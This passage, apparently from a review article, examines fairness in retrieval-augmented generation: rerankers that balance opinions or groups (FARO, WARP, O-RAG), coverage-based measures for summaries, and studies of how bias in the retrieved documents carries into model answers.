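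Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat the choice of documents as an optimisation problem. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who built PIR.) Their method, FARO, looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted bias of the answers within a limit:

$$\max \sum \text{relevance} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |R_b| \le 0.1$$

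R_b is the share of answers that favour one group minus the share that favour the other, over a whole set of questions. To predict it, the researchers measure how strongly a document in each position sways a particular language model. FARO then adds a bonus or penalty to each document's relevance score according to its group and position, finds the best arrangement for each question, and repeats this for 81 strengths of adjustment. It keeps the most relevant result that meets the limit on R_b.

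The groups were left-leaning and right-leaning statements in one test, and women and men described in biographies in the other. The two tests, four language models and three set sizes (two, three or five documents) made 24 combinations, and the measured bias ended up within the limit in 17 of them. FARO's sets scored between 0.81 and 1.00 for relevance, on a scale where 1 is the relevance of the ordinary top results and 0 is that of the least relevant of 20 candidates. For Llama with five political statements, the bias went from −0.25 to 0.04 with almost no loss of relevance. For Qwen with three statements, it went from −0.47 to 0.05, but relevance dropped to 0.81.

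To balance a model's answers, FARO may deliberately retrieve an unbalanced set of documents. If the model leans left, for example, FARO retrieves more right-leaning statements. That could make sense for the multiple-choice questions in the experiment, which the researchers designed so that neither side should win. But in a summary of what sellers think, it would give the model an unrepresentative sample of their opinions. The limit also applies only across the whole set of questions, so FARO could meet it even if half the answers favoured the left and half favoured the right.

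A single correction can also be wrong for some topics. If a system favours men on some topics and women on others, a fixed bonus for women will reduce the gap where men are favoured and widen it where women are. Park and colleagues therefore trained a reranker with separate settings for each of nine topics.

Tikoo, Lunardi, Zhao and Park and their colleagues grouped documents in their tests by opinion or by the people described, never by author. The same rerankers could enforce shares for author groups if each document were labeled with its author's group, but the effect on answer quality might be quite different. A biography of a less relevant woman is a poor answer to a question about leaders in a field, but a new seller's post about a fee may be just as useful as an established seller's. In that case, swapping one for the other would do little harm to the answer.

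### Controlling opinions and authors together

None of these rerankers controls opinions and author groups at the same time. FARO handles one two-way division at a time, and WARP handles one scale of opinion. Agrawal and colleagues' objective for O-RAG includes both opinions and author groups, but they didn't optimise it directly.

A simple extension of WARP would break ties by author group. When several reviews would reduce W1 equally, the algorithm could pick the one whose author group is furthest below its target share, and use similarity to break any remaining ties. The current step would still reduce W1 by the same amount, and the candidates would all be on topic. The operator might still want a minimum similarity score, so that a review that mentions breakfast only in passing doesn't displace a detailed one.

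The reranker needs a target for each combination of opinion and group. If it matches the shares of opinions and the shares of groups separately, the resulting set can still show each group's opinions reversed, as in the example of sellers and the fee. One could check the result with the measure that Oesterling and colleagues designed, since its list of groups can include combinations such as "new sellers who oppose the fee".

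Small sets limit how far this can go. The hotel's reviews contain four combinations, and a set of 20 can't match them exactly:

| Reviewers | Share of reviews | Exact number out of 20 | Rounded | Number out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From abroad, satisfied | 8% | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| From abroad, complain of noise | 2% | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Domestic, satisfied | 52% | 10.4 | 10 | 26 |
| Domestic, complain of noise | 38% | 7.6 | 8 | 19 |

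The rounded set has exactly the right split of opinion and share of guests from abroad, but none of those guests complains about noise. The smallest set that matches all four shares has 50 reviews, and only one of them represents the guests from abroad who complained about noise.

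## Does a balanced set of documents produce a balanced answer?

Suppose a reranker has worked perfectly, and the language model receives ten reviews of the hotel, six from satisfied guests and four from guests who complain about noise. The answer can still mislead, because it also depends on which points the model includes, how it words them and which it puts first.

### How writing changes the balance

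Models save space by merging points. If two of the complaints are about traffic, one about thin walls and one about the bar downstairs, the answer may reduce them to "some guests mentioned noise". The reader no longer learns that a room away from the street might avoid the traffic noise. Models can also merge opposing views into a sentence like "Opinions on noise were mixed", which fits a 60/40 split as well as 90/10 or 10/90.

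A length limit forces some views out. If a 100-word summary of 1,000 reviews divided its words in proportion, an opinion found in five reviews would get half a word. The model has to leave that opinion out or give it far more than its share. A retriever that can return only ten documents has the same problem.

The order of the sentences probably matters too. An answer that describes the friendly staff first and mentions the noise in its last line gives a better impression of the hotel than the same sentences in reverse.

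A model can also create balance that the documents lack. Agrawal and colleagues asked ChatGPT in January 2026 what small business owners think of current tax policy, and the answer included both appreciation for some tax cuts and complaints about complexity and unfairness. As they point out, a reader can't tell whether that balance came from the sources or from a learned tendency to present views evenly. This tendency is misleading when opinion is lopsided, for example if nine in ten sellers oppose a fee and the answer gives each side one sentence.

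### Measuring the balance of a summary

Labelled documents are easy to count, but one sentence of a summary may combine several of them, so researchers have to work out which documents each part of the summary reflects. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the summary's words and meaning with the texts from each group to calculate each group's share of the summary. Ratio fairness requires these shares to match the groups' shares of the source texts, while equal fairness requires every group to have the same share. They used ratio fairness in most of their tests, and counted a summary as unfair if any group's share fell below 80% of its share of the source.

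Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object that shares ignore repetition. If six guests praise the staff, one sentence can cover all six, and repeating it to give them their share of the text would only waste space. They measure instead how well the summary covers each group's documents:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|\,|S|}\sum_{d\in D_k}\sum_{s\in S} p(d,s), \qquad \mathrm{EC} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p-p_k|$$

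Equal Coverage (EC) is 0 when the summary covers every group equally well. A language model estimates p(d,s), the probability that document d supports sentence s of the summary. The average of p(d,s) over D_k, the documents from group k, and S, the sentences in the summary, is p_k. The same average over all the documents is p, and K is the number of groups.

In the hotel example, suppose all six satisfied guests praise both the staff and the breakfast, and the four complaints are the ones about traffic, thin walls and the bar. Here are two possible summaries:

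- Summary A: "The staff were friendly. The breakfast was good. Traffic kept some guests awake."
- Summary B: "The staff were friendly. Noise kept some guests awake."

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from satisfied / complaining guests | 67% / 33% | 50% / 50% |
| Coverage of satisfied guests | 12 of 18 = 0.67 | 6 of 12 = 0.50 |
| Coverage of complaining guests | 2 of 12 = 0.17 | 4 of 8 = 0.50 |
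| Equal Coverage (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0 |

The coverage rows count pairs of one review and one sentence. In summary A, the six satisfied guests' reviews and three sentences make 18 pairs, and the review supports the sentence in 12 of them. If we count sentences, A scores slightly better on ratio fairness, because it is seven percentage points from the 60/40 split in the reviews and B is ten points away. B scores much better on Equal Coverage, because its sentence about noise covers all four complaints, while A's sentence about traffic covers only two.

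Neither measure shows whether the summary describes how common each view is. A review that reads "Couldn't sleep, traffic all night" supports the claim that noise kept some guests awake, but no single review can support the claim that it kept 40% of them awake. A measure that compares sentences with one review at a time would therefore give no credit for the 40% claim, even though it is the most informative sentence in the summary.

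Equal Coverage also ignores direction. If a system covers complaints too thinly for one hotel and too fully for the next, both summaries score badly, but the system has no consistent lean. To detect a consistent lean, Li and colleagues use a second measure, Coverage Parity:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|\mathbb E(C_k)\bigr|$$

C_k contains the coverage of each document from group k minus the average coverage in its set, across all the summaries. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a score well above 0 means that the system tends to favour the same group from summary to summary.

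The researchers picked 25 summaries of product reviews on which Equal Coverage and a proportional measure disagreed, to see which measure matched people's judgement. Annotators agreed with Equal Coverage on 17 and with the proportional measure on eight. This suggests that Equal Coverage is closer to people's judgement, but the sample is small.

Both teams tested models that are now several generations old and found considerable imbalance. By the 80% rule, GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair 74% of the time. The groups in that test were the five star ratings, and each set held only eight reviews, so if only one reviewer gave a particular rating, that group's views had to make up about 10% of the summary for it to pass. Zhang and colleagues found that summaries written by people often failed too, which suggests that part of the problem is fitting many views into few words. Adding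 a definition of fairness to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's failure rate only from 51% to 47%.

The 13 models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.068 and 0.088 for Equal Coverage on Amazon reviews. Sentences picked at random from the reviews scored 0.062, so individual summaries were only slightly less even than a random selection. But the models' errors were more consistent, and all 13 leaned towards negative reviews on average. The researchers also split the results for six of the models by the majority opinion in each set of reviews. When most of the reviews were negative, all six over-represented the negative ones. When most were positive, five of the six over-represented the positive ones, but by less. Those six models therefore seem to have generally favoured both the majority opinion and negative reviews.

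### When the model reads every opinion

The clearest way to separate viewpoints lost in writing from those lost in retrieval is to skip retrieval and give the model every opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) did this with 18 models. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions. One was whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and the other was how AI had changed the respondent's life. Each model summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question at once.

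A smaller model then scored how well the summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. The researchers had trained this model on 3,600 examples in which people wrote their own opinion on a question and rated summaries of other people's opinions. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.5, so the score for a single opinion is rough, but averages over hundreds of opinions are more useful.

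The researchers defined minorities in two ways. The first counted respondents who said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. These people's opinions scored lower than the rest in every model's summaries. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

The second way was to look for opinions whose embeddings lay unusually far from their neighbours'. On tariffs, the researchers searched separately among people who expected a positive, negative or neutral effect, and on AI they searched within clusters of similar answers. These outliers scored lower in most models' summaries, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they repeated the test on all ten of their questions, with 300 opinions each, the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. Every model had a gap of at least 0.031.

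These gaps are consistent but fairly small. The judge's scale compresses the five-point scale that people used, so a gap of 0.125 equals one point on the original scale. The largest gap is therefore about two-thirds of a point, and the average gap for outliers is a little under a third of a point. A typical outlier's opinion was somewhat less visible in the summary, but the averages don't show how many opinions were left out entirely.

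Neither group quite represents a minority viewpoint, meaning an opinion that few people in the collection hold. People who think they are in the minority may be mistaken. One example is a respondent who wasn't sure what effect the tariffs would have, a common answer. The outliers include someone who uses AI to help brew kombucha. Any short summary of 1,000 answers would leave that out, with little loss to the person who wrote it. Fewer than one in ten of the people in either group belonged to both. The survey recorded which side each respondent took on tariffs, so a more direct test could compare the larger and smaller sides.

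The model received every opinion, so retrieval can't have caused the gaps. A better model might not close them, because a summary of limited length will usually resemble common opinions more than rare ones, whoever writes it. Human summaries of the same length would show how much of the gap is avoidable. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

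The researchers found no sign that the order of the comments mattered. With 500 or 1,000 comments in the prompt, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-30B represented the early, middle and late ones about equally well. In the tests of factual questions described earlier, by contrast, models relied more on documents in certain positions. But if 200 people share an opinion, the summary can represent the last person's comment because the model picked up the same point from the first person's. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether position matters for an opinion that appears only once.

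### How much retrieval bias reaches the answer

The model's writing matters less if the answer simply follows the documents. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how closely it does so. They trained embedding models to favour one side by varying amounts, connected them to six language models, and checked how the answers changed. In the political test, the system retrieved one document for each question, and the language model then chose between a liberal and a conservative answer. They scored bias from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative) and modelled it as a straight line:

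$$R_b = s\,E_b + L_b + \varepsilon$$

R_b is the bias of the finished answers, E_b is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L_b is the bias of the language model when it answers without documents. The sensitivity, s, is the fraction of a change in the documents' bias that reaches the answers, and ε covers everything else. The line fitted all six models well, but their sensitivity varied. The table gives the political results for four of the models.

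| Language model | Bias without documents | Bias with the ordinary embedding model (documents at −0.43) | Document bias that makes the answers neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

When its documents were balanced overall, Llama 405B gave almost balanced answers, even though it leaned strongly to the left without documents. Mistral's answers would still have leaned left. A straight line through its two results in the table gives a bias of about −0.29 when the documents are balanced, which means choosing the liberal answer about 64% of the time.

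Gemma 27B hardly responded to the documents. By the same calculation, its sensitivity was about 0.1, compared with 1.0 for Llama 405B. Its answers stayed near the centre whichever way the documents leaned. This looks fair on questions where neither side should win, but it would be a fault in a summary of seller opinion, which should change when the sellers' opinions do.

In a second test, the questions asked for a famous person and the documents favoured men or women. All six models followed the documents closely, but their answers named equal numbers of men and women only when the documents favoured women by between 0.32 and 0.38. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend biasing retrieval in the opposite direction to the language model's bias. Like FARO, this approach would suit such questions better than it would suit summaries of opinion.

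Each answer in the experiment drew on a single document, so the documents could be balanced across many questions but not within one answer. This limits how well the results apply to opinion queries, where a model might have to combine six positive reviews and four negative ones. The model's own lean may influence that task more or less than it influences a choice between two statements.

*Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems* (Avula, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used larger sets of documents and broader questions. The researchers turned 46 Wikipedia topics into 368 questions, such as how a topic had changed over time, and gave Llama and Mistral models 8, 16 or 32 passages for each. They grouped passages by the gender and region of their subjects, not their authors. They used another model to identify which passages supported each sentence of an answer.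 They then gave more weight to sentences that resembled the rest of the answer, and compared each group's share of the total weight with a target.

The answers were further from the target than the retrieved passages were, regardless of how many passages were retrieved, but the gap shrank as the number increased. Most of the imbalance in the answers came from retrieval. Each additional unit of imbalance in the retrieved set was associated with an additional 0.97 units in the answer with eight passages, and 0.77 units with 32. Given the same passages, larger models generally stayed closer to the target than smaller ones from the same family.

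Some of the extra imbalance in the answers may come from the way Avula and colleagues measured it. They counted every passage in the retrieved set, giving somewhat more weight to those near the top, but counted only the passages that supported a sentence in the answer. If an answer draws on three of eight passages, its group shares will usually be less balanced than those of all eight, even if the model picks the three at random. This objection applies less to the finding that answers inherit the documents' imbalance than to the finding that models add to it.

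### Do better documents lead to better answers?

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether people preferred answers written from the posts O-RAG retrieved. For each of 48 questions about the seller forum, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one answer from O-RAG's posts and one from the ordinary index's posts. Five of the researchers' colleagues then compared the answers without knowing which system each came from. They preferred O-RAG's answer for 38 of the 48 questions (79.2%, 95% confidence interval 65.0% to 89.5%).

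The annotators had to choose the answer that better reflected "a diverse and holistic range of opinions". This criterion is about variety, so an answer that exaggerated a disagreement could do well. The annotators didn't see how opinion on the forum was divided, so they couldn't judge whether an answer presented the views in the right proportions.

Relevance could also explain part of the preference, because O-RAG retrieved more posts about the subject of each question. In one published pair of answers, about the forum's moderators, the answer from the ordinary index listed the kinds of help sellers ask for, with the caveat that the posts didn't show whether moderators provide it. O-RAG's answer described opinion as mixed but generally positive, and reported that for several sellers only moderators had solved the problem. O-RAG's answer is clearly more useful, but largely because the posts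 it drew on contained opinions about moderators.

Thakur and colleagues used AI judges to test WARP's effect on answers. For each of their 156 questions, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3, Amazon Nova Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 compared an answer based on reranked documents with one based on the ordinary top results. Each judge saw the pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its preference changed with the order. An answer needed the votes of three judges to win. These are the results with five documents:

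| Method | Won | Lost | Tied | Share of decided comparisons won | Share of all comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 Minimizer | 51 | 8 | 97 | 86% | 33% |
| DPP on sentiment | 54 | 7 | 95 | 89% | 35% |
| WassRank OT | 66 | 28 | 62 | 70% | 42% |
| MMR | 39 | 8 | 109 | 83% | 25% |
| Random choice | 16 | 36 | 104 | 31% | 10% |

The paper's headline win rate of 86% for the W1 Minimizer, WARP's main variant, excludes ties, which made up 62% of comparisons. With ties included, it won only a third of comparisons, and the DPP, which aims for variety rather than a target split, did slightly better.

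Many of the ties don't mean the answers were equally good. The tie rate ranged from 46% for Claude to 79% for Nova Pro, mostly because some judges more often favoured whichever answer came first. When Claude was the only judge, the W1 Minimizer won 78 comparisons, lost 21 and tied 57. Its win rate fell to 79% of decided comparisons but rose to 50% of all comparisons. Both percentages therefore depend heavily on the voting rule, but the method won far more often than it lost under either rule.

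Claude's verdicts also varied by collection. The W1 Minimizer won 39 comparisons and lost 4 on hotel reviews, and won 29 and lost 8 on car reviews. On the seller forums, where it retrieved the smallest share of on-topic documents, it won 10 and lost 9. This fits the suspicion that the judges were partly rewarding relevance.

In the main test, the judges looked for answers that covered the full range of opinion and represented it in proportion. Thakur and colleagues also had them apply these two standards separately. For proportion, the researchers told the judges how opinion was divided.

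| Share of all comparisons won, five documents | W1 Minimizer | DPP on sentiment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges reward correct proportions | 34% | 26% | 8 points |
| Judges reward viewpoints mentioned | 38% | 35% | 3 points |

The W1 Minimizer's lead shrank mainly because the DPP gained nine points when the judges stopped penalising it for the wrong proportions. Both leads are small, since eight points is about 12 of the 156 questions and three points is about five. The judges compared each method only with the ordinary ranking, so the table doesn't show how often they would have preferred the W1 Minimizer's answer to the DPP's.

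Still, the result under the first standard is a good sign that answers can preserve the proportions of the documents they draw on. A comparison method that sampled documents to match the true split won 35%, only one percentage point more than the W1 Minimizer, so the small remaining error in the documents' proportions seems to have made little difference to the answers.

The benefit of reranking also shrank as the model read more documents. In the main test, the W1 Minimizer's wins fell from 51 with five documents to 32 with ten and 27 with 20, while its ties rose to 124. Thakur and colleagues suggest that reading more documents can let the model average out some of the imbalance in an ordinary ranking. An operator who gives the model 20 reviews instead of five may therefore gain less from reranking them.

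### What readers learn from the answer

In live products, such as the research agents in the DeepTRACE audit, outsiders can rarely tell whether a one-sided answer came from retrieval or from writing, because they can see the answer and its cited sources but usually not the documents the model retrieved but did not use. The audit also measured only whether an answer covered each side, so a product that always gave each side one paragraph would pass, even on a question where nine in ten people agree.

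The most important outcome is how readers think opinion is split after they finish the answer. Agrawal and colleagues include this in O-RAG's objective, as the distance between the true distribution of opinion and the one a reader infers, but they didn't measure it. Thakur and colleagues didn't test their answers on users either.

The distance between the hotel's reviews and readers' impression of them could be large even when the retrieved documents are balanced. Suppose 60% of the reviews are at +10 and 40% are at −10, and the model receives ten reviews in exactly that ratio. It writes that "most guests enjoyed their stay, though some mentioned noise", and readers take this to mean that 15% complained. W1 is 0 for the documents and 5 for the readers' impression, the same as if the system had retrieved 17 positive reviews and three negative ones.

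Stating a number would remove much of this ambiguity, and the number doesn't have to come from the retrieved set. A system such as WARP has already labelled the whole collection to calculate its target. The software could insert "400 of 1,000 reviews complain of noise" into the answer, and the model could use the ten retrieved reviews to explain what the complaints are about. The retrieved set would then not have to match the collection's proportions exactly, leaving room for rare opinions such as the complaint about the lifts.
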